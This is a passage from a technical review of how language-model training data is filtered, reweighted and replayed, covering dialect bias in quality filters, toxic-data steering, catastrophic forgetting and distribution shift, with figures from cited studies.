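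The detector performs poorly. Native speakers of AAL checked a sample of the documents it flagged and found features of AAL in fewer than half, and in only 23 per cent of those where the detector's confidence was highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares of AAL are therefore uncertain, and some of the 30-fold drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may be due to the removal of spam.

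Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly. Most were more likely to keep mainstream English associated with white Americans than to keep AAL, particularly when the AAL came from social media or song lyrics. Simpler filters can do similar damage. The developers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. Going by the document counts in *Data Caricatures*, this removed about 8 per cent of all pages but 37 per cent of those that the detector labelled as AAL. The filter also changed which grammatical features were common in the remaining AAL.

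Keeping more of this text would not be enough to represent African American Language (AAL) well. Deas and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 might be unsuitable for an LLM to imitate and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. Some texts resembling AAL came from companies' social media accounts.

Social class affects the scores too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the type of filter used for GPT-3, using American high school newspapers matched to demographic data for their areas. The filter gave higher scores to writing typical of wealthier and better-educated groups. *Language Models* (2023) notes that the filter's scores in this study did not match other standards of quality, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer prize.

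Evidence on rare subjects is less direct. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the FineWeb-Edu filter scored some subject areas, such as science, much higher than others, so the usual thresholds over-represent the high-scoring areas. A good page on a low-scoring subject is kept only if it scores well above that subject's average. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines ten filters using web pages where people describe themselves, lists cruder rules based on length, repetition, symbols and common English words. These rules could plausibly remove a parts catalogue or a glossary of an endangered language along with the junk.

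Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal these losses. Deas and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions come from academic exams or video captions. A model can therefore improve on these benchmarks while getting worse at understanding a teenager's text messages.

### When toxic text is useful

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality also made models worse at recognising toxic text, and led them to produce more of it.

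In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

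A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its internal space, so concepts have to overlap. In a toy model, the rarer a pattern was in training, the more its direction overlapped with others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing a model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated abilities. With more examples, the direction for toxicity should be easier to isolate. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal states of the model whose training data was 25 per cent 4chan than from those of the model trained on clean data.

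They then tried to suppress toxicity by steering, which means finding the direction associated with toxicity in some of the model's components and shifting the internal states away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) for completions of two sets of prompts. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much the steering damaged the model.

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
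|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at a similar loss, especially on ToxiGen. The benefit is less general than the paper's title suggests, though. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model raised the loss by about the same amount. At those settings, the 4chan model was much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. Above 10 per cent, adding more 4chan text made the steered model more toxic again.

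The result also depends on what the developer does after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToxiGen score to similar levels in both models, 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 10 per cent model. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5.

These are small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, and 4chan differs from C4 in slang, topics and format as well as toxicity. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment. Their results show that a developer can't judge a sample's value from the behaviour it would encourage if training stopped there, but they don't justify leaving toxic text in the training data of a model that will get no later treatment.

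### Lowering the weight instead

If low-scoring text may be useful, a developer could keep it and reduce its influence. Zhao and colleagues propose this in their work on ADAPT, a method presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. ADAPT trains on every sample but multiplies each one's loss by a weight:

total loss = Σ wᵢ L(xᵢ; θ).

Dropping samples is a special case of this formula. A filter sets wᵢ to 1 for the samples it keeps and 0 for the rest. Changing the mixture of sources amounts to giving every sample from a source the same weight. ADAPT allows any weight for any sample, and it works as follows:

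1. The training software draws an ordinary batch from the pool, without filtering.
2. It turns each sample into an embedding and measures the similarity to a small validation set of trusted examples, which serves as the target set.
3. It converts the similarities into weights, so that samples resembling the target set get more.
4. It multiplies each sample's loss by its weight and updates the model.
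5. It calculates new weights as training continues, because similarities change with the model.

In plain gradient descent, the update is θ′ = θ − η Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ), so a sample with weight wᵢ in effect has its own learning rate, η wᵢ. With η = 0.01, a sample with weight 1.5 trains at a rate of 0.015 and one with weight 0.2 at 0.002. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, in which the weights reflect coarse patterns early in training and finer differences in meaning later.

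The ADAPT paper reports that the method beat offline selection, offline mixing and earlier online methods in both instruction tuning and large-scale pretraining, generalising better across benchmarks for the same amount of computation. Matching computation matters because ADAPT uses as much of it on a sample with a weight of 0.01 as on one with a weight of 1, whereas a filter doesn't train on the samples it drops.

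Better results across several benchmarks are evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting, where a method improves one test at the expense of the others. They are weaker evidence about text that benchmarks seldom include. Because ADAPT relies on a target set, it can miss the value of text in unfamiliar dialects, as gradient alignment can. Wu warns that badly calibrated weights can exaggerate a narrow signal and harm generalisation.

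### Weights that reinforce themselves

Recalculating weights from a changing model creates another risk. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in supervised fine-tuning, with weights on individual tokens instead of whole samples. Its main comparison is with DFT, an existing method that weights each token in a response by the probability the current model assigns to it. This is meant to avoid pushing the model towards responses that conflict with what it has already learned.

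Suppose the model gives one correct token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. DFT gives the first token six times the weight of the second. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the first has 18 times the weight. The model therefore learns most from the tokens it already favors, which strengthens its early preferences.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 medical questions. The correlation between its token probabilities and their original values quickly fell to about 0.8. The probabilities of the tokens that were most likely at the start rose close to 1, while those of the least likely fell towards zero. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but weaker effect.

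The proposed remedy, PriFT, calculates the weights once from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. Its simplest version uses the same formula as DFT. The two were compared on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, which attempted each test problem 16 times after fine-tuning. Average accuracy was 35.9 per cent with DFT, higher than before fine-tuning, and 39.7 per cent with PriFT. The share of problems solved at least once was 64.1 per cent before fine-tuning. It fell to 53.9 per cent with DFT and rose to 68.6 per cent with PriFT.

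PriFT did not always prevent this narrowing. On a second model, with eight billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once fell from 66.4 to 63.8 per cent with PriFT and to 57.4 per cent with DFT. Results were also substantially worse when the copy that supplied the weights was frozen later, after it had been fine-tuned on 2,000 samples.

PriFT also provides only weak evidence that gradual weights work better than dropping tokens outright. Its second version gives each token a weight of either 1 or 0, which keeps or drops it. A token is kept if the original model gave a combined probability of at least half to that token and all others no more likely than it. This version scored higher on average in mathematics than the gradual version, 40.7 per cent against 39.7 on the first model and 39.2 against 36.7 on the second. The two were about equal in a programming test. In these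 experiments, which model supplied the scores generally mattered more than whether the weights were gradual.

A frozen model can still undervalue material it never learned. In the medical experiment, training on the half of the tokens to which the original model assigned the lowest probabilities gave 35.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.6 per cent for the other half. A general model assigns low probabilities to the specialist terms it needs to learn.

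PriFT's experiments do not show that ADAPT drifts in the same way. DFT weights the training data by the model's own confidence, while ADAPT compares samples with a fixed set of outside examples, which should limit the feedback loop. Feedback also works differently under a rule that gives more weight to high-loss samples, because neglected samples, as well as junk, keep their high loss and therefore their high weight.

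Weights calculated during training can also be stable. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed LARE, which weights each source in proportion to 1/√(the source's recent average loss). This favours sources that the model already predicts well, much as DFT favours well-predicted tokens, but the square root weakens the feedback. They tested LARE on a mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Soon after the weights were first applied, the ratio of the mathematics weight to the general-knowledge weight settled at around 2.3, and it ended at 2.4.

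The model trained with LARE's weights saw the same data as one trained without weights, yet it scored 39.8 per cent on GSM8K rather than 27.7, and 32.2 per cent on MMLU rather than 31.4. In this case, emphasising one kind of text did not require discarding another. But LARE gives every page in a source the same weight, so it can't give junk pages less weight than good pages from the same source.

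### Dropping or down-weighting

Text that is recognisably useless, such as exact copies and corrupted files, should be discarded, because keeping it even at a low weight wastes computation. It therefore makes sense to combine filtering with weighting, as Wang and colleagues do in *Filter-then-Weight*. Their ablations suggest that separating the two steps accounts for most of the method's advantage when gradients are noisy.

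It is harder to decide what to do with text that scores low only because it is unlike the good set. Suppose 10 per cent of the pages in a pool score high, and a dialect that makes up 0.1 per cent of the pool always scores low. A filter that keeps only high-scoring pages removes the dialect entirely. If low-scoring pages instead get a weight of 0.1, and high-scoring pages a weight of 1, the low-scoring pages supply 0.09 / (0.10 + 0.09), or about 47 per cent, of the total weight, and the dialect supplies about 0.05 per cent. The dialect keeps about half its original share, but so does all other low-scoring text, including any junk.

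Down-weighting in this way means running the full training computation on nine low-scoring pages for every high-scoring one. Keeping a random tenth of the low-scoring pages and training on them at full weight takes less computation, because the developer trains on only 19 of every 100 pages in the pool. The average update from any given state of the model is the same, though individual updates are noisier. GPT-3's developers also included a random element in their filter, which let through some low-scoring pages.

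Random thinning is usually the better choice for pretraining, because text is plentiful. Down-weighting suits small fine-tuning sets, where a dropped sample may be the only one of its kind. The weights should come from trusted examples or a frozen model, or at least have a lower limit that stops them from drifting to zero. With either method, a random sample of the rejected text makes a good test set, because a sharp rise in loss on one kind of page shows what the model is losing.

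## How can a model be updated on new data without losing old abilities?

Updating a model on new data can make it lose abilities it has already learned. Most remedies keep some old data, or a substitute for it, in the update.

### Why new training erases old abilities

The formula behind gradient alignment also describes forgetting. One small training step on a new sample changes the loss on old data by about −η g(new) · g(old), so the old loss rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions. At the start of an update this effect is small, because a well-trained model's average gradient on its old data is close to zero. After that, the harm grows roughly with the square of the distance moved:

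rise in old loss ≈ ½ Δ · HΔ,

where Δ is the total change in the parameters since the update began and H is the curvature of the loss on old data. Moving twice as far in the same direction does about four times the damage.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its loss on old data is a² and its loss on new data is (a + b − 1)². Gradient descent on the new data raises a and b equally until a = b = 0.5. This reduces the new loss to zero but raises the old loss from 0 to 0.25. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 would have made both losses zero, but the new loss alone doesn't favor that solution over a = b = 0.5.

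Replay provides that reason by putting old data into the objective:

total loss = (1 − r) × loss on new data + r × loss on old data.

Here r is the replay share. Developers usually fill a fraction r of the training data with old samples, which has the same effect on average. In the example, any r above zero makes a = 0, b = 1 the best solution.

Suppose the model has only the parameter a, so that the new loss is (a − 1)². The best compromise is a = 1 − r. With r = 0.2, the new loss is 0.04 and the old loss is 0.64. The first model could learn without forgetting because it had spare capacity, but in this one, improving one ability makes the other worse.

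### Penalising changed predictions

A developer can also protect old abilities by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before the update and penalising any change in its predictions on old text:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × average of Σ p log(p / q).

For each possible next token, p is the probability assigned by the frozen copy and q is the probability assigned by the model in training. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the frozen copy gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the model in training gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

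Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the actual next token in the old text, while the penalty only trains it to keep its earlier predictions. The penalty's gradients are less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used this penalty to test how much spare capacity matters. They trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, and improving its Spanish made its English worse. Developers pretrain some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, and those models may be the hardest to update.

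Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but the model then needs more training steps to learn the same material. Marek and colleagues found that, below a certain rate, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and brought no further benefit. When they used replay, the model forgot little even at a high learning rate.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters themselves:

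total loss = loss on new data + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

where Fᵢ estimates how much the model's old predictions depend on parameter i. Once the developer has computed these estimates, EWC needs no old data.

### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches by training models on 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, one release at a time. In the main experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens from the first release and then on about 2.9 billion tokens at each of the next 113 steps, for a total of 440 billion. They ran more than 150 experiments.

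The alternative was to retrain from scratch about every two years on all the data available by then. The seven resulting models were trained on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as continual updating used.

The table gives each method's average loss per token minus that of a model trained on all the months at once. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means the updated model gives the correct token about 8 per cent less probability. After each update, Li and colleagues tested the model on earlier months, the month it had just trained on, and later months.

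| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Penalty on changed predictions (LwF) | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Penalty on changed parameters (EWC) | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
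| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, which mixes older data into each update, the model learned each new month's data best but forgot earlier months. Using half of each update for replay prevented most of the forgetting, though the model learned the new data slightly less well. Lowering the peak learning rate from one update to the next prevented the rest. When every month got an equal share of the update, the model learned new data poorly, because by the end more than 99 per cent of each update was replay.

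The continually trained model matched the retrained ones on old months and beat them on current ones, with far less computation. But it had trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained model. When Li and colleagues limited it to the same 220 billion tokens, the retrained model did better on both earlier months (−0.003 against 0.025) and current ones (0.037 against 0.055). Continual training saves computation by reusing one model instead of starting again seven times. The retrained models were also up to two years out of date when tested. A developer could reduce that disadvantage by retraining more often, but this would take more computation.

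LwF ("learning without forgetting") made no difference here, which is surprising because a similar penalty worked well for Marek and colleagues. One likely reason is that LwF in its original form compares predictions on the new data, which contain little of what the model is about to forget. Li and colleagues also tuned every method on only the first ten months, when there was little to forget, so they may have chosen too weak a penalty.

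When preparing the data, they left out a popular quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from every month, so it would have used information from later months to judge earlier pages. Anyone curating a stream of data faces this risk. They also removed duplicates only within each month, because comparing new pages with old ones might have deleted an updated page in which only a few important facts had changed.

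No method did well on later months, and replay made the losses there slightly worse.

### Subjects that change and subjects that don't

The right amount of replay depends on the subject. The next table shows current-period results for four specialised tests, on the same kind of scale, where lower is better.

| Test | No replay | Half replay | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
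| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Replay can teach a model outdated answers in subjects with concept drift, where the correct answers change over time. A programming answer from 2014 may recommend a command that no longer works, whereas mathematical answers stay correct for decades. Replay also helps less with newer subjects. Old web pages contain plenty about NumPy, a Python library that dates from 1995, but for PyTorch, a Python library from 2016, replay uses part of the training for pages written before the library existed.

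Facts in Wikipedia needed less replay than one might expect. A model's performance on a given month's facts often peaked years after it had trained on that month's web pages, even without replay. New web pages repeat many old facts, so an update on fresh text includes some replay of common knowledge. The forgetting barely showed in average scores on 22 standard tests of general ability, which were 49.6 per cent for the final model without replay, 50.1 for half replay and 50.6 for the final retrained model.

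A developer could set a separate replay share for each source, high for mathematics and low for software documentation, but would need some knowledge of how quickly each subject changes. Several newer methods instead try to choose what to replay based on the model's own losses.

### Replaying the most surprising samples

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) ranks old samples by surprise, defined as the model's average loss per token. After each task, it keeps the samples with the highest loss in a small memory buffer, with an equal quota for every task. The idea is that a model forgets hard or unusual samples first.

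One study fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on a sequence of short classification and language-understanding tasks. It compared surprise-based selection of samples for replay with the usual baseline, reservoir sampling, which gives every incoming sample the same chance of staying in the buffer. On a standard sequence of four tasks, average final accuracy was 76.9 per cent with reservoir sampling and 77.2 per cent with surprise-based selection. On a sequence of 15 tasks, the scores were 69.1 and 72.1 per cent. Published accuracy for fine-tuning on the longer sequence without replay was only 7.4 per cent, so both replay methods greatly improved accuracy.

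Most of the three-point gain on the long sequence probably has little to do with surprise. SuRe uses information about where one task ends and the next begins, and reservoir sampling doesn't. Hazard and colleagues also tested a random buffer with equal quotas, filled after each task. With room for 500 samples, it scored 72.4 per cent, about 0.7 points below the 73.1 of a surprise-based buffer filled at the same point. The surprise-based buffer led by 1.5 points with room for 1,500 samples, but the random buffer was slightly ahead with room for 150. As with LEAD and RDS+ on instruction data, much of the benefit came from balancing the kinds of data.

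Choosing old samples by surprise helped more when fewer of them were replayed. With one old sample for every 16 new ones, the surprise-based buffer beat the balanced random buffer by 1.7 points.

Selecting by surprise is equivalent to the high-loss rule, so it also tends to select junk. Replay makes this worse because the model can train on a mislabelled sample in a small buffer many times. These experiments hardly tested this problem, since their tasks came from well-known benchmarks with fairly clean labels. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge two earlier comparisons, from 2018 and 2022, in which selecting by surprise did poorly. When they scored only the label instead of the whole sample, accuracy on the long sequence fell to 61.2 per cent. They suggest that a few surprising categories crowded the others out of the buffer.

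A simpler addition did more than surprise. They kept a slowly changing average of the trained parameters:

θ_slow ← β θ_slow + (1 − β) θ_fast, with β around 0.995.

Training updates the fast parameters, but the finished model uses the slow ones, which are a running average of the fast ones. A change that lasts only a few steps hardly affects this average. With the 500-sample buffer, using the averaged parameters raised the balanced random method from 72.4 to 73.9 per cent and the surprise method from 73.1 to 75.0 per cent. Training on all the tasks together gave 76.3 per cent.

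Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, instead borrow from research on human memory. They give each old sample a memory strength m, which starts at 1 and shrinks as training continues:

m ← m × exp[−(α + γ × loss score) / S].

Samples with a high loss fade faster. Each replay resets m to 1 and increases the sample's stability, S, so the sample fades more slowly next time. The software replays weak samples more often and gradually lengthens the gaps between replay sessions.

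On a sequence of three tasks, MSSR raised the average scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 1.4 to 1.7 points over replay at fixed intervals, and added about 5 per cent to training time. On a sequence of 11 tasks, one model's accuracy on the first task was 62 per cent without replay, 76 with fixed replay and 78 with MSSR, so most of the protection came from using any replay at all. MSSR's advantage over fixed replay was much larger on the ARC science questions, where the same model scored 57 per cent with MSSR and 43 with fixed replay. However, memory strength is only an estimate of what the model has forgotten, and it depends on several constants that the developer must choose.

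### Letting observed forgetting set the share

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measure forgetting directly. Their method, RoD, extends reducible loss by using a different reference model for each kind of text:

score of new text = current loss − loss of a specialist trained only on the new data

score of old text = current loss − loss of the original model

At each step, the software draws twice as many candidate examples as it needs, split equally between new and old data, and trains on the highest-scoring half. The share of old data replayed in training therefore depends on the scores and is not set in advance.

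Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 1.6 under the current model and 1.0 under the specialist, while an old page of Python code has a loss of 0.45 under the current model and 0.40 under the original one. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives scores of 0.6 and 0.05, so the legal passage is selected for training first. Later, the legal loss has fallen to 1.05 and the Python loss has risen to 0.60. The scores are now 0.05 and 0.20, so the Python page is selected instead. There is almost no replay at first, because an unchanged model has forgotten nothing, and replay increases as the model forgets.

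Thede and colleagues adapted several models to legal or German text, training on about 12 billion tokens each time, and compared RoD with fixed replay shares. Lower is better in the last three columns of the table.

| Model and new text | Replay share | Loss on new text | Rise in general loss | Drop in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
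| | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| | RoD (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | None | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | 65% | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| | RoD (16% on average) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

On legal text, general loss rose 13 per cent less with RoD than with 20 per cent replay, and test accuracy fell 0.6 points less. These gains are modest and come from one run of each method. Thede and colleagues emphasise a 43 per cent reduction in the rise in general loss compared with 10 per cent replay, but the 20 per cent run is a fairer comparison because RoD ended up using 21 per cent replay.

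On German text, the Qwen model lost more test accuracy with RoD than with any of the fixed replay shares, mostly in reasoning and mathematics, even though its general loss rose less than with 17 per cent replay. Qwen's original training data are not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead. A model can lower its loss on another model's training data by learning that data, without necessarily preserving what it knew before.

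RoD replayed what the models were forgetting. When the Nemotron model learned German, how much it forgot each category without replay correlated at 0.88 with how heavily RoD sampled that category. RoD sampled some kinds of web text at about twice their normal rate and mathematics textbooks, which the model remembered well, less often than usual.

However, choosing the most-forgotten samples did not fully explain the gains. When Thede and colleagues fixed the replay share and used forgetting scores only to choose the old samples, the results were about the same as with random replay. Scoring the new samples too helped the model learn the new text. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new samples competed for the same places, even though the average replay share was unchanged. With a fixed replay share, random replay from a broad set of old data is therefore hard to improve on.

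RoD's main attraction is that it avoids a search for the right share, but this may not save much computation. RoD needs a specialist model, which takes roughly one extra training run. It also scores two candidates for every one it uses, which increases the computation for training by up to two thirds if a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a full training pass. In total, RoD takes about as much computation as trying two or three fixed shares.

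Batches chosen for a small model can also be used to train a larger one. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that RoD chose for a model with 4 billion parameters and used them to train one with 35 billion. The larger model did about as well as it did with 32 per cent fixed replay. Its loss on new text was 1.751, against 1.753 with fixed replay, and its test accuracy fell by 5.0 points, against 4.4.

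### When the original data are missing

Most developers, including Qwen's, do not publish their pretraining data, so others who update a released model usually cannot replay it during further training. But a language model can write text that resembles what it trained on, and Marek and colleagues used such text for replay.

In the first experiment, a tiny model was trained on four arithmetic and sorting tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, it lost its accuracy on each earlier task. In a second version, a copy of the model was frozen before each new task and used to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Adding those examples to the training data eliminated the forgetting without storing any old data.

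A more realistic test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then fine-tuned on mathematics. The penalty on changed predictions reduced forgetting equally well with real pretraining text and with text the model had generated. Ordinary next-token replay did slightly worse. With LoRA, which trains only add-on parameters, the model learned less than with full fine-tuning and forgot more.

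They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the chat model still produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code. Using the penalty with either this text or Olmo 3's public training data almost completely prevented a drop in scores on three general-knowledge and science tests.

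Ordinary replay of the Olmo 3 data, by contrast, caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn a second new dataset alongside Verilog. When the available text is only a substitute for the original data, the penalty seems much safer than next-token replay.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters and a single new task. Self-generated text may also protect common abilities better than rare ones. If a dialect makes up 0.01 per cent of a model's output, 10,000 generated passages will contain about one example of it.

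### Updating a large model in practice

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger update, in which the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a released model with 397 billion parameters, mainly for legal, tax and news work. The training combined data rehearsal (another name for replay) with limits on changes to the model's parameters and outputs.

Researchers working with the data company DatologyAI curated 200 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the more than 19 trillion in the public and proprietary collections they drew on. They filtered the text, removed duplicates and rephrased some of it. The Qwen model already followed instructions, and continued pretraining on raw documents tends to damage that ability. The rephrased text was meant to be closer in form to the examples used in later training.

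After this stage, they merged models to protect general abilities. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of the parameters before and after an update:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after.

In Thede and colleagues' legal experiment, merging alone was weaker than replay. A merge with λ = 0.8 had the same loss on legal text as 20 per cent replay (0.970), but its general loss rose by 0.390, compared with 0.082 for replay. Chen and colleagues followed merging with preference training and reinforcement learning. They left out a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because they had found that it caused rapid forgetting even with broad data.

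The finished model averaged 78.5 per cent across all the tests except adversarial testing, compared with 73.0 for the original Qwen model. Its legal average rose from 73.3 to 78.4, and its average on general abilities from 73.5 to 76.7. Much of the general gain came from long documents. Without that category, the general average rose from 76.0 to 76.9.

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, with its score falling from 43.9 to 39.9. In their results, however, factual accuracy also fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and robustness, which they list under safety, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. They compare the original model with one that has been through every stage, so we can't tell from these figures how much replay contributed or which stage caused the declines.

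The final training run for this model cost less than $450,000 in computing, so a team could afford to repeat it when the law or the tax rules change. Throughout training, its developers compared each version with the original on a reduced set of tests that included coding. Those coding tests were mostly short programming exercises, while the final ones used longer software tasks, so the monitoring may have missed part of the loss in coding ability.

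## Does a model trained on selected data hold up when the data change?

Data selection has worked fairly well when the new data resemble the target set. There are few direct tests of other kinds of change, and their results conflict. In one test, models trained on samples with high loss or large gradients did worse on shifted data than models trained on random samples.

### How seldom researchers test this

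Most selection studies take the target set and the test from the same source. Ivison and colleagues, for example, gave their selectors sample questions from the tests they later used for scoring. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers typically evaluate selection only on the target task. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) notes that most studies stop after one stage of fine-tuning, although developers often fine-tune the same model several times.

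The gap remains even in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, a careful comparison that involved training more than 1,200 models. Its one experiment with changed data selected training examples from CAD, a hate-speech dataset, and tested the models on another, DynaHate. But the validation examples that guided the selection also came from DynaHate, so the selector had already used the new kind of data.

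They offer only predictions for the harder case, where the selector has no examples of the new data. They expect difficult examples to work better, because easy ones often contain shortcuts. Suppose a model has to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. If many contradictions in the training data contain the word "not", those examples are easy, and a model trained on them may just learn to look for "not". They also expect selection by similarity to a target set to work worse, because it may move the training data further from the new data.

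Selection can itself create a distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwriting dataset from which illegible characters are removed. People write some characters unclearly more often than others, so the cleaned dataset contains too few examples of those characters. A quality filter that drops informal writing has much the same effect.

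Tamang and colleagues group the remedies for covariate shift by whether the developer has labelled examples, unlabelled examples or no data from the new distribution. This distinction also matters for data selection, because a target set is useful only if someone can collect it.

### How much real prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much people's requests to a chatbot vary. They used 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts in three ways:

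- by period, into 12 equal blocks that they call months
- by type of user, according to how early somebody started using the service and how many prompts they sent a day
- by place, using nine locations such as California, Moscow and Tokyo.

Each comparison was between a model fine-tuned on prompts and responses from one part of the data and an "oracle" model fine-tuned on the same amount of data from the part used for testing. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table gives averages for three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which is close to 1 when two collections of text are hard to tell apart. Random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96.

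| What changed | Similarity | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a "73% average loss", meaning that the shifted model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons. The figure does not measure a drop in accuracy, since a model can lose most comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse.

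The result for time period looks mild partly because the two models trained on overlapping data. One Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 and its oracle on months 0 to 7, so about half of the oracle's data came from the same early months. On prompts from month 7, the model lost 53 per cent of comparisons with the oracle and won 30 per cent. Losses generally rose as the gap between training and testing grew.

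The result for type of user is harder to explain. By the similarity score, two types of user differ slightly less than two periods do, yet the shifted model lost twice as often. General differences in data quality can't be the reason, because each group's model was the oracle in some comparisons and the shifted model in others. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. An oracle trained on those users' prompts has probably seen near copies of the test questions.

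Language may explain some of the effect of place. One example from Paris is in French, although the researchers tried to keep only English conversations. A larger model did not help with any of the three changes. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

None of these models were trained on actively selected data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether selection makes the problem worse. But it does show that a target set can be very narrow without anyone noticing. A set of 1,000 prompts from early, heavy users is a poor guide to what late, occasional users need, even if the two groups' prompts score as fairly similar on an automatic measure.

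### When the data shift towards the target set

Conditions are most favourable for selection when the pool differs from the data the model will be used on and the target set represents those data well. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) tested this in *Train on Validation (ToV)* by varying how closely the pool matched the target.

Their method starts from the gradient dot product, η g(x) · g(z), which estimates how much a step on a pool sample x helps a target example z. Swapping x and z leaves this number unchanged, so a step on z lowers the loss on x by about the same amount. There is therefore no need to try out each pool sample. The developer can train a copy of the model briefly on the target set and see which pool samples it now predicts differently:

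score(x) = L(x; θ) − L(x; θ after brief training on the target set).

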